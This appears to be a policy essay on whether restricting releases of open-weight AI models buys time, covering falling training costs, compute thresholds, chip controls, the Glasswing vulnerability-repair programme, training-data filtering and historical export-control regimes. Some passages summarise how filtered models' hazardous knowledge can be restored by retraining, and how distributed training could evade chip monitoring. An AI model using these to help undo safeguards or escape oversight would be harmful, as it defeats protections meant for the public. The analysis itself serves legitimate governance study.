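A high starting price adds little protection. If the capability first cost $500 million, like today's frontier training runs, it would take only 11 months longer to reach $1 million if the cost fell sixfold each year. The rate of decline matters much more, and researchers' estimates of it differ by a factor of 20.

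### Where the rates come from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest rate. It uses over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 that measure how well models predicted the next word in two standard collections of text. The computation needed for equally good predictions halved about every eight months, falling almost threefold a year. This rate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. It leaves out the later training that teaches models to reason at length, a major source of recent progress.

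The factor of six comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index. The paper gives each of 179 models a capability score *S* and assumes that *S* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the training computation in FLOP, *k* is how much extra computation helps, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The paper's central values are 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, which give a factor of almost six. But the researchers could estimate *k* from only 12 models, all made by Meta. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of four, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20.

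The rates of 16 and 60 come from a single analysis, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Aaron Scher chose a series of scores on a combined index, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each score, he found the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them and drew a line through them. On the median line, the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, while a weighted average of the lines gives almost 60. Some lines rest on only two or three models, and one implies an absurd decline by a factor of 30,000 a year.

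These rates differ so much partly because the studies measured different things. Scher measured how quickly followers catch up with a capability that somebody has already demonstrated. Followers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on the answers of models that have reached it. Ho and colleagues wanted to isolate improvements in method, so in 2025 they excluded models they knew were distilled. Scher's measure is the right one for a release restriction, because a developer outside the arrangement will use any help available.

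Scher's numbers are still uncertain. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader suspected that the high result came from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both, but the average fell only to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The reader accepted this but still thought the rates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks. Their forecasts were still close. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match one strong DeepSeek model with a twentieth of its computation, and the reader predicted about a thirteenth.

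Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and gives a best guess that the cost falls by a factor of ten each year, with a likely range of two to 50. At the tenfold rate, the $100 million capability costs $1 million after two years. Ten seems the most sensible figure to plan with, provided governments also prepare for a much faster decline.

### Would a restriction slow the decline?

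All of these rates come from a period when developers published many strong models. Epoch AI suspects that better training data, including text written by other models, explains much of the recent progress. In one early case, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's performance, while its own training took 3% of the computation. If developer states stopped releasing their most capable models, followers would have fewer strong models to train from, and costs might fall more slowly. But a restriction cannot withdraw methods and models that are already public, so costs would continue to fall.

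Small developers may also benefit less from new methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that trained small models with and without various inventions of the past decade. An earlier estimate was that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a less than 100-fold gain, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the remainder came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. The larger of the two was the switch to the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use. It made training about six times more efficient in the smallest runs they compared and 26 times more efficient in runs 30 times larger.

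This is encouraging if the worry is a hobbyist with a few chips, but much less so if it is a developer with $1 million. At $2 an hour for one of Nvidia's H100 chips, that sum buys roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times more than the largest of these experiments used. Anyone training at that scale can get the transformer's full advantage. The experiments also left out later-stage training, and because they stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, the figures for large runs are long extrapolations.

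### What the final run leaves out

The cost of training falls faster than the amount of computation required, because chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts this improvement at about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a factor of three a year for better methods, it gives a factor of 3.9 a year, so the fall from $100 million to $1 million takes 3.4 years instead of 4.2. Export controls or a chip shortage could cancel the gain from cheaper chips for some buyers.

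Other costs fall more slowly. A developer also pays for data, for experiments and failed runs, and for people who know how to train large models. Suppose these cost $20 million and stay constant. If the cost of the final run falls by a factor of six each year, it drops from $100 million to $2.8 million in two years, but the whole project still costs almost $23 million.

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented example among strong open-weight models. DeepSeek reported that the final run took 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The company said this excluded earlier research and experiments. It later put the additional training that turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 at $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during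 its history. That hardware also served customers and trained other models, so the true cost of V3 lies between $5.6 million and SemiAnalysis's figure.

No comparable accounts have been published for newer Chinese models, but their training costs can be roughly estimated from the computation they used. If an H100 averages 40% of its top speed and costs $2 an hour, the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $8 million, and the largest Chinese runs, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about $28 million. So the final run for a model several months behind the frontier already costs far less than $100 million, and the other expenses probably do more to keep newcomers out.

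Skilled staff may be the most important of these. Scher estimates that the people who can advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands. He also reports that about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones fail takes far more computing power. A follower can skip much of this work if the leader publishes its methods or fails to keep them secret.

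### Why the leaders get there first

Cheaper training does not by itself let followers overtake leaders. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, in which every developer can build something better with the money it already has. The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to methods that need less data.

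Suppose a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and none can yet afford to train a model with a particular dangerous capability. As training gets more efficient, the large company can afford it first, later the medium-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has moved on to something more powerful. In reality its budget also grows, so its lead may widen.

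This supports starting with a few states, whose officials can discover a danger and prepare defences before others catch up. But the access effect then brings in new developers every year, some in states that never joined. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that the United States could pause development alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would probably last "a couple of years".

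Whether the leaders' advantage helps with defence depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader whose spending grows every year with a follower whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from better methods and chips, but the leader's advantage in effective computation grows without limit. Even so, the paper proves that the gap in performance eventually closes on any measure that has a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap usually persists. It closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation.

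The danger from some skills probably levels off. Once a model's instructions are good enough for a novice to make a known pathogen, a better model adds little to the danger, and the leader's newer model does not make the follower's any safer. Hacking is more of a contest, because a bank with the best available model may keep finding and fixing its flaws before attackers with an older model can exploit them. Cheaper training therefore threatens a restriction aimed at biological weapons more than one aimed at hacking.

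### Thresholds that age

The performance effect also undermines any rule that identifies dangerous models by a fixed amount of computation. If the computation needed for a capability falls tenfold each year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 next year and 10^24 the year after. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, like one of the tests in China's draft controls, would cover the first developer to reach the capability but miss nearly all later ones.

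Lower compute thresholds last longer, but not indefinitely. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval from 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the ban threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, a developer could match R1 within the 10^24 limit about seven months later.

Governments could lower the computation threshold every year by the estimated rate of decline, but they would then have to supervise more developers, including many with harmless models, and would still not know the correct rate. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives a range of three to 60 and expects that rules based on computation would become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. MIRI's treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which would slow the decline. For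 a restriction limited to releases, it would be simpler to test what each model can do and use computation only to decide which models to test first.

### Free to download, expensive to run

One reply to these worries is that running a very large model takes expensive machines even if its weights are free. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights takes 18 of them. According to MIRI's treaty, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than most individuals could spend.

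But an attacker can rent the chips. At $2 an hour each, 18 chips cost $36 an hour, or less than $900 a day. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, yet the finished model can run on a few, as Barnett points out. The cost of running a large model therefore does far more to limit how many copies someone can use at once than to prevent a single attack. Renting leaves records, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should check their customers' identities and watch for suspicious use. Those checks would not catch an attacker who owned the machines or rented them from a careless provider abroad.

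Cheaper training sometimes shifts the expense to running the model, since many recent models reason at length before they answer. But running costs are falling too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better chips and more efficient models together cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The high cost of running a model is therefore a temporary obstacle, and a weak one against a well-funded group.

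### Can governments control the chips?

A stronger reply is that training still takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can monitor and withhold. If outsiders cannot get enough chips, falling costs may not help them for some time.

The computation needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling, which weakens limits on how many chips people may hold. MIRI's treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. On those chips, repeating the computation behind Kimi K2.5 would take about 29 years today. After two years of better methods, matching the model would take about three years if the computation needed fell by a factor of three each year, ten months if it fell by a factor of six, and six weeks if it fell by a factor of 16. These figures assume that a model small enough to train on 16 chips could be as capable as Kimi K2.5, which is much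 larger. Better methods also weaken limits on larger groups of chips, including the American rule of November 2026 on remote access.

Small models have repeatedly caught up with older large ones. Scher compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one has less than half as many parameters and took about a tenth of the computation to train, yet it did better on most tests when it reasoned before answering. The two were about equal before the later stages of training. Alibaba had also trained the small model partly on the answers of larger Qwen3 models, and the comparison leaves out the computation used for those models. A developer without access to a strong model to train on might not have done as well.

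Developers can also spread training across many sites, each too small to attract attention. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on machines on three continents, connected by the ordinary internet. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1% of the estimate for Kimi K2.5. The run shows that the method works, but not that it can produce a near-frontier model. Google has trained much larger models across several data centres, but it owns the fast private network between them, which a group trying to hide would not have.

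Barnett suggests that if distributed training improves, governments could cap the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, lower the number of chips allowed without inspection, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that such training creates. A skilled group might disguise the traffic. The other two measures would bring inspectors to many more places and require the cooperation of every country where somebody could assemble a few dozen chips, far more countries than a small group of developer states.

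## How much time would a restriction buy, and at what cost?

Under the assumptions below, a restriction that doesn't cover one capable developer keeps a dangerous capability from the public for about seven months. If that developer's government joins, the delay increases to about 17 months. The delay is most useful when defenders can finish their work before it ends, which is more likely for hacking than for biological weapons.

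### Adding up the ways out

A restricted capability can reach the public in three ways. A developer outside the arrangement may publish an equivalent model, somebody may leak the weights, or falling costs may let a newcomer train and publish an equivalent. Suppose that each of these happens independently and at a constant rate. If the average wait for one of them is *m* months, its rate is 1/*m* per month. The rates add up, so the expected time until the first escape is

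*D* = 1 / (1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂ + 1/*m*₃)

Nobody has measured these waits. If they are 12 months for the outside developer, 60 for a leak and 24 for the newcomer, *D* is 7.1 months. If the outside developer's government also forbids publication and the developer obeys, only the leak and the newcomer remain, and *D* rises to 17.1 months.

These averages include a few very long delays. The chance that the restriction lasts at least *t* months is *e*^(−*t*/*D*), which gives defenders the following odds of finishing in time.

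| Time defenders need | Outside developer free to publish | Outside developer also restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 65% | 84% |
| 12 months | 18% | 50% |
| 24 months | 3% | 25% |

Twelve months is a high estimate if the outsider is Chinese, since China's developers trail by roughly four to seven months in dangerous skills. An average wait of six months would cut *D* to 4.4. Preventing every leak adds less than a month while the outsider can still publish, but almost seven months once it has joined the restriction and cannot.

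The constant rate for newcomers is the least realistic assumption, because more developers can afford the training as costs fall. If that rate starts at 1/24 per month and doubles every year, the expected delay drops from 17 months to 11 if the outsider joins the arrangement, and from seven months to six if it doesn't. A restriction also adds no delay for models that their developers would have kept private anyway.

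### Using the time to prepare

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should use the time a restriction buys to strengthen defences, and should not expect to stop the spread for good. She was replying to Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep models that could help terrorists out of circulation indefinitely.

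Her argument depends on AI capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, getting cheaper to reproduce while staying equally dangerous. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by watching the big enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

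Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen it by delaying the release of equivalent models, and she supports temporary delays. They can also start preparing sooner if they forecast capabilities better, for instance by running trials of how much a model helps novices. She thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making such pathogens.

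So she objects to a permanent ban much more than to a short delay by a few states. She also admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together. A new technique could end the buffer overnight by making models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the preparations by when they take effect. Some make an attack harder or riskier to attempt, such as better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them abroad. Others make an attempt less likely to succeed, such as networks for sharing information about new threats. The rest limit the damage afterwards, such as backup systems and plans for rapid repair. Most of these measures work whichever model the attacker uses, so they remain useful after the buffer ends. They can also make it safer to publish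 later models, which is why Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a way to keep the benefits of openness.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

The closest thing to a trial of this idea began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, so that they could repair their software before others had a similar model. In June it invited about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The programme shows what defenders can do with a head start, although no law required Anthropic to limit access and the model was a closed service.

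Companies that could repair their own code worked quickly. According to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed.

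Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, went much more slowly. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to maintainers of such software. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
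| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers produced about 100 patches a month between the two dates, while the backlog tripled. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The true backlog is probably smaller, since maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and more than half of the reports went out without an independent check. The November count also includes flaws found by other Claude models. Even when a patch exists, it protects only the people who install it.

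Outsiders have questioned the figures. About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger and found 421 fixes on the dashboard but 202 in the ledger (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

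The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. He is right that the public cannot check most of the findings, but it is harder to accept that Mythos has no lead. AISI recorded one of its largest jumps in hacking ability when it tested Mythos Preview, though its tests measure attacks more than the search for flaws in real software. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos is also better at finding those flaws, unless Mozilla simply searched harder the second time.

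Open-weight models came close to Mythos Preview within about half a year. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights less than four months after Glasswing began, but Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models at hacking. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), suggests that Z.AI had published GLM-5.3's weights by early September, about five months after Glasswing began. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI's estimate that it trailed closed models by six to seven months in hacking would put it slightly below.

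Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in five or six months, but that was not enough time for volunteers to work through thousands of reports. Paying more people to check and repair open-source software might have achieved more than a few extra months of secrecy would have.

### Why biology takes longer

A software company can write a patch once and send it to every customer over the internet. Hospitals and power stations may take much longer to install it, especially on old equipment, but each machine that gets the patch is safe from that flaw.

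Toner suggests defending against disease by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines or drugs that work against many viruses. Governments could introduce screening fairly quickly, since suppliers can check orders with software. Vaccines take much longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. That was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Nobody can prepare a specific vaccine for a virus that an attacker has not yet designed.

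If a defence takes two years, the restriction has a 3% chance of lasting that long while an outsider can publish, and a 25% chance if the outsider has joined. Governments would therefore have to start work on biological defences well before a dangerous model exists. A few states could still gain time for quicker measures, such as DNA screening.

### How much danger does a release add?

Delaying a release prevents only its marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with the model beyond what they can already do with other models, search engines and human help. That risk depends heavily on timing, because the first public model with a dangerous skill adds more risk than the fifth.

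Kimi K3 shows how hard this is to judge. In joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it completed the whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly available closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 therefore added no new ability, but it made an existing one available in a form that no provider could monitor or switch off. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so success there does not mean that the model could break into a well-protected company.

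Lambert has tried to use actual events to judge the marginal risk. Earlier in October he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but described this as an acceleration rather than a new kind of danger. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible harm.

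By 30 October, Lambert still largely held his view but had become less comfortable with it, writing that he was "nervous about it". Researchers had disclosed so many critical flaws that people were calling the month "Black October", and the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain.

His comparison is also flawed because GLM-5.3 appeared after defenders had spent about five months using Mythos Preview to fix software. If little went wrong in September, that may be partly because defenders had already fixed many of the easiest targets. A release in April would have given attackers the same skill before those repairs. It might not have caused a disaster, but the calm after GLM-5.3 does not show that the delay was unnecessary.

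October's disclosures are equally weak evidence that open-weight models cause great harm. Defenders also find and disclose flaws, often using closed models, and finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A criminal using the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 would still have to get people to visit a particular website. So far the evidence fits a moderate increase in hacking better than a collapse of essential services. It is little help in judging the risk of biological weapons, where a single successful attack could outweigh years without one.

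### Who pays for the delay?

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an outside company. A business can adapt the model to its work and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it, whereas a closed provider can change or retire a model that customers depend on. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also needs access to the weights. Bernardi and colleagues add that open weights spread decision-making power and limit the dominance of a few companies.

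Open models also put downward pressure on prices. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task with the closed Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with the open GLM-5.2. A customer who had to use the closed model would pay about two and a half times as much for these tasks.

The combined value of these benefits is much harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a study which found that open-source software may eventually contribute about 2.2% of national income worldwide, but they acknowledge that there is little direct research on open-weight models. Most ordinary software is far below any danger threshold, so a narrow restriction would deprive users only of the improvement that the newest models offer, and only for the length of the delay, while a broad restriction would deprive them of far more.

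Restricting a model also denies it to some defenders. Even after the June expansion, Glasswing covered only about 200 organisations. Others could still use weaker public models, which helped a good deal. Anthropic says its business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly faster than open-source volunteers could because they were repairing their own code. In October it opened its strongest models to more security professionals, with three levels of access. But a private company still decides who qualifies, and the American government showed in June that it can cut off those who do. If states restrict a model that defenders need, they should also require its developer to give vetted defenders access before attackers obtain an equivalent.

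Enforcing a restriction also takes resources. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear non-proliferation has required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontations. Inspectors at least had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium. Telling a few companies to wait several months would require far less. The comparison becomes more apt if governments try to prolong the restriction for years, because they would have to police a growing number of people who could train the same model.

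### Release after tests

Governments could let developers publish any model that passed tests for specific dangers, instead of delaying every powerful model. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system of this kind, in which the evidence of safety determines how widely a developer may share a model. If a model's safety were in doubt, its developer might be allowed to share it only with approved researchers, or to offer it to the public only as a service.

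If most models were safe, delaying only the dangerous ones would deprive users of much less access than delaying them all. Suppose ten models cross a size threshold in a year, two of them are dangerous, and testing takes a month. If all ten are delayed by seven months, users lose 70 months of access in total. If the eight safe models are released after one month and only the other two wait seven, users lose 22 months. The dangerous models stay private for seven months in both cases.

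The main risk is that a dangerous model passes the test. Even if testers remove its safeguards first, somebody might later find a better way to bring out its abilities. The pass mark should also change as defences improve. A model that can exploit a common flaw in hospital software might fail in April, giving hospitals time to install the patch, and pass in December once they have.

### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

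Another option is to let developers publish a model if they have removed dangerous material from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the most thorough public test of this approach. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

Their filter flagged any training document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms drawn from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the training documents. In a milder version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put back those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

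The researchers then used multiple-choice questions to test the models' knowledge of biology that could be misused. Models can often guess the answers, and always picking the longest one scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could guess, and also ran a harder version that never showed the model the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general abilities showed no clear loss.

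The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million word fragments of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless retraining did not affect the filtered models, but training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of the best added safeguards.

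The attack was still small. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $200 at $5 an hour, so a determined group could go much further. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The questions and documents they used had cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might need rarer expertise, but they did not test how much material an attacker would need.

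A filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes dangerous text largely prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the abstract. This weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, because an attacker could then read it without the model's help.

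The results may not apply to frontier models. The test models used about 1/250 of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, and they were weak even for their size. A much more capable model might work out missing facts from the ordinary biology it has learned. The tests also measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to guide someone through laboratory work.

Filtering information about dangerous viruses out of the training data would make a model less useful to the students and scientists who study those viruses, but no less useful for translation or accounting. A developer could publish the filtered model and give vetted biologists a private version with the missing material added in later training. States could then allow early release of the public version and restrict only the private one. In hacking, attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge, so testing and a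 limited delay are more practical than filtering.

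## How do small supplier groups compare with universal agreements?

Small groups of supplier states have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles, usually alongside a broader agreement. They mostly controlled physical goods, which each new buyer has to obtain separately. The closest precedent for model weights is encryption software, and the United States dropped most of its export controls on encryption in 2000. Restrictions on model releases would start from a better position than encryption controls did, because far fewer countries can build the models than could write encryption software.

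### Three groups and their wider partners

Members of a supplier group agree on a list of sensitive items, and each member writes the list into its own export law. A company that wants to sell a listed item abroad applies to its own government, which asks who the buyer is and what the item is for. Members tell each other about refusals so that a competitor in another member state does not take the sale. No treaty binds them, and they have no formal way to punish a member that approves a sale the others oppose.

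The table pairs three of these groups with the wider agreements in the same field. The membership figures for the two largest treaties come from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Supplier group | Founding members | Main rule | Wider agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan | Sell listed nuclear items only to buyers who accept inspections and promise not to make explosives | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970, 191 parties |
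| Australia Group, 1985 | Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, United States and the ten members of the European Community | License materials and equipment useful for chemical weapons, and later for biological ones | Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975; Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997, 193 parties |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan | Presume refusal for missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km | Hague Code of Conduct, 2002, over 140 states |

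National officials apply these rules in different ways. A nuclear supplier gets formal assurances from the buyer's government before licensing a reactor export. A member of the Australia Group consults any member that has recently refused essentially the same sale. Members of the missile regime almost always refuse to export a complete long-range missile, but they judge most components case by case.

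### What the groups stopped and what they missed

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting the next year and published its rules in 1978. That year France, a founding member, pulled out of a deal to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American pressure probably influenced France more than the group's rules did, but the rules made it less likely that another supplier would replace France.

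Pakistan built its bomb by enriching uranium instead. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a Dutch company that served a European enrichment consortium, and went home in 1975 with designs for its centrifuges. Pakistan bought many of the parts from Western companies, often items that the control lists did not cover. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and ordered parts from a factory in Malaysia, which was outside the group. Western governments broke up the network only after intercepting a shipment to Libya in October 2003.

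Khan's designs, like model weights, were easy to copy. But each of his customers still needed thousands of precisely made parts, which gave governments many chances to intervene. Someone who has downloaded a model needs only chips to run it, and can rent them.

The Australia Group formed after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. In one of the group's early failures, the West German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the 1980s, even though West Germany was a founding member. A German court later sent the company's head to prison. The group's clearest success is that outsiders copied its rules. In 2002 China, which had never joined, adopted controls on chemicals and disease agents that closely followed the group's lists. This shows that a small group can set a standard for states outside it, though it does not prove that the controls prevented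 a weapon.

Export licensing also doesn't cover domestic purchases. The cult Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals in Japan, another founding member, and used them to make the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo underground in 1995. A rule on model releases would avoid this gap if it covered publication itself, wherever the people downloading the model live.

The missile regime's best-known success is the cancellation of the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 km that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. Argentina relied heavily on West German and Italian companies, whose governments came under pressure after 1987 to cut off the help. Argentina cancelled the project in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993. It was also short of money, and its new president wanted better relations with Washington, so the regime was only partly responsible for the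 cancellation.

North Korea was the missile control regime's greatest failure. It copied Soviet Scud missiles, which it had probably obtained from Egypt, and then developed larger ones. It sold missiles or missile technology to countries including Iran, Syria and Pakistan. The regime had no leverage over a supplier that stayed outside it and wanted the money. A release restriction would face the same problem if one capable developer remained free to publish, except that North Korea had to supply each customer separately.

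### What do studies find?

Research on nuclear weapons supports modest claims for supply controls. Matthew Kroenig found in 2009 that states receiving sensitive nuclear help, such as an enrichment plant, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, which suggests that withholding such help matters. Lisa Langdon Koch argued in 2019 that controls slowed weapons programmes by pushing them towards slower, more difficult methods. R. Scott Kemp was more sceptical, arguing in 2014 that many countries could build simple centrifuges with their own engineers, so controls on imported parts could not be relied on for long. A similar concern about AI is that training models will become cheap enough for newcomers.

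Dinshaw Mistry's 2003 study of missile programmes likewise found that the regime helped to stop or delay some of them but did much less against determined states that had their own engineers or a supplier outside the regime.

The effects of supplier groups are difficult to separate from those of the treaties. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made states less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the possibility that the states that join are less interested in them anyway. The nuclear suppliers also depend on the treaty system, because the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has nearly universal membership, carries out the inspections they require buyers to accept. A treaty member that seeks nuclear weapons therefore faces export refusals and inspections while also breaking its treaty commitment.

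The missile regime came closest to operating alone, since the Hague Code did not exist for the regime's first 15 years. Even then, treaties covered the nuclear and biological warheads that made missiles most alarming. The Code is also a weak complement to the regime, since it calls for restraint and advance notice of launches but bans no missiles. There is therefore no clean historical test of a small group acting alone, and the closest case had mixed results, as Condor II was cancelled but North Korea still exported missiles.

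### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the United States kept most strong encryption on the same export list as weapons because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations. The American version had 128-bit keys, which nobody could break this way.

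Publication made the controls hard to enforce. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charging him. The rules exempted printed books, so PGP's supporters printed the program's code, carried the books out of the country and scanned the pages in Europe. Anybody could then legally download the result.

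Foreign companies also sold competing products. In 1999 researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A foreign bank that could not buy a secure American product could often buy one elsewhere. The controls therefore cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from a determined buyer.

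Encryption also had a supplier group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 states founded in 1996 to coordinate exports of arms and sensitive technology. Its control list included encryption but exempted software already in the public domain. Its members also disagreed about the aim. In 1999 the German government paid for work on GNU Privacy Guard, a free encryption program similar to PGP. A small arrangement on AI could face the same disagreement if one member saw open-weight models as dangerous and another saw them as a way to avoid depending on foreign companies.

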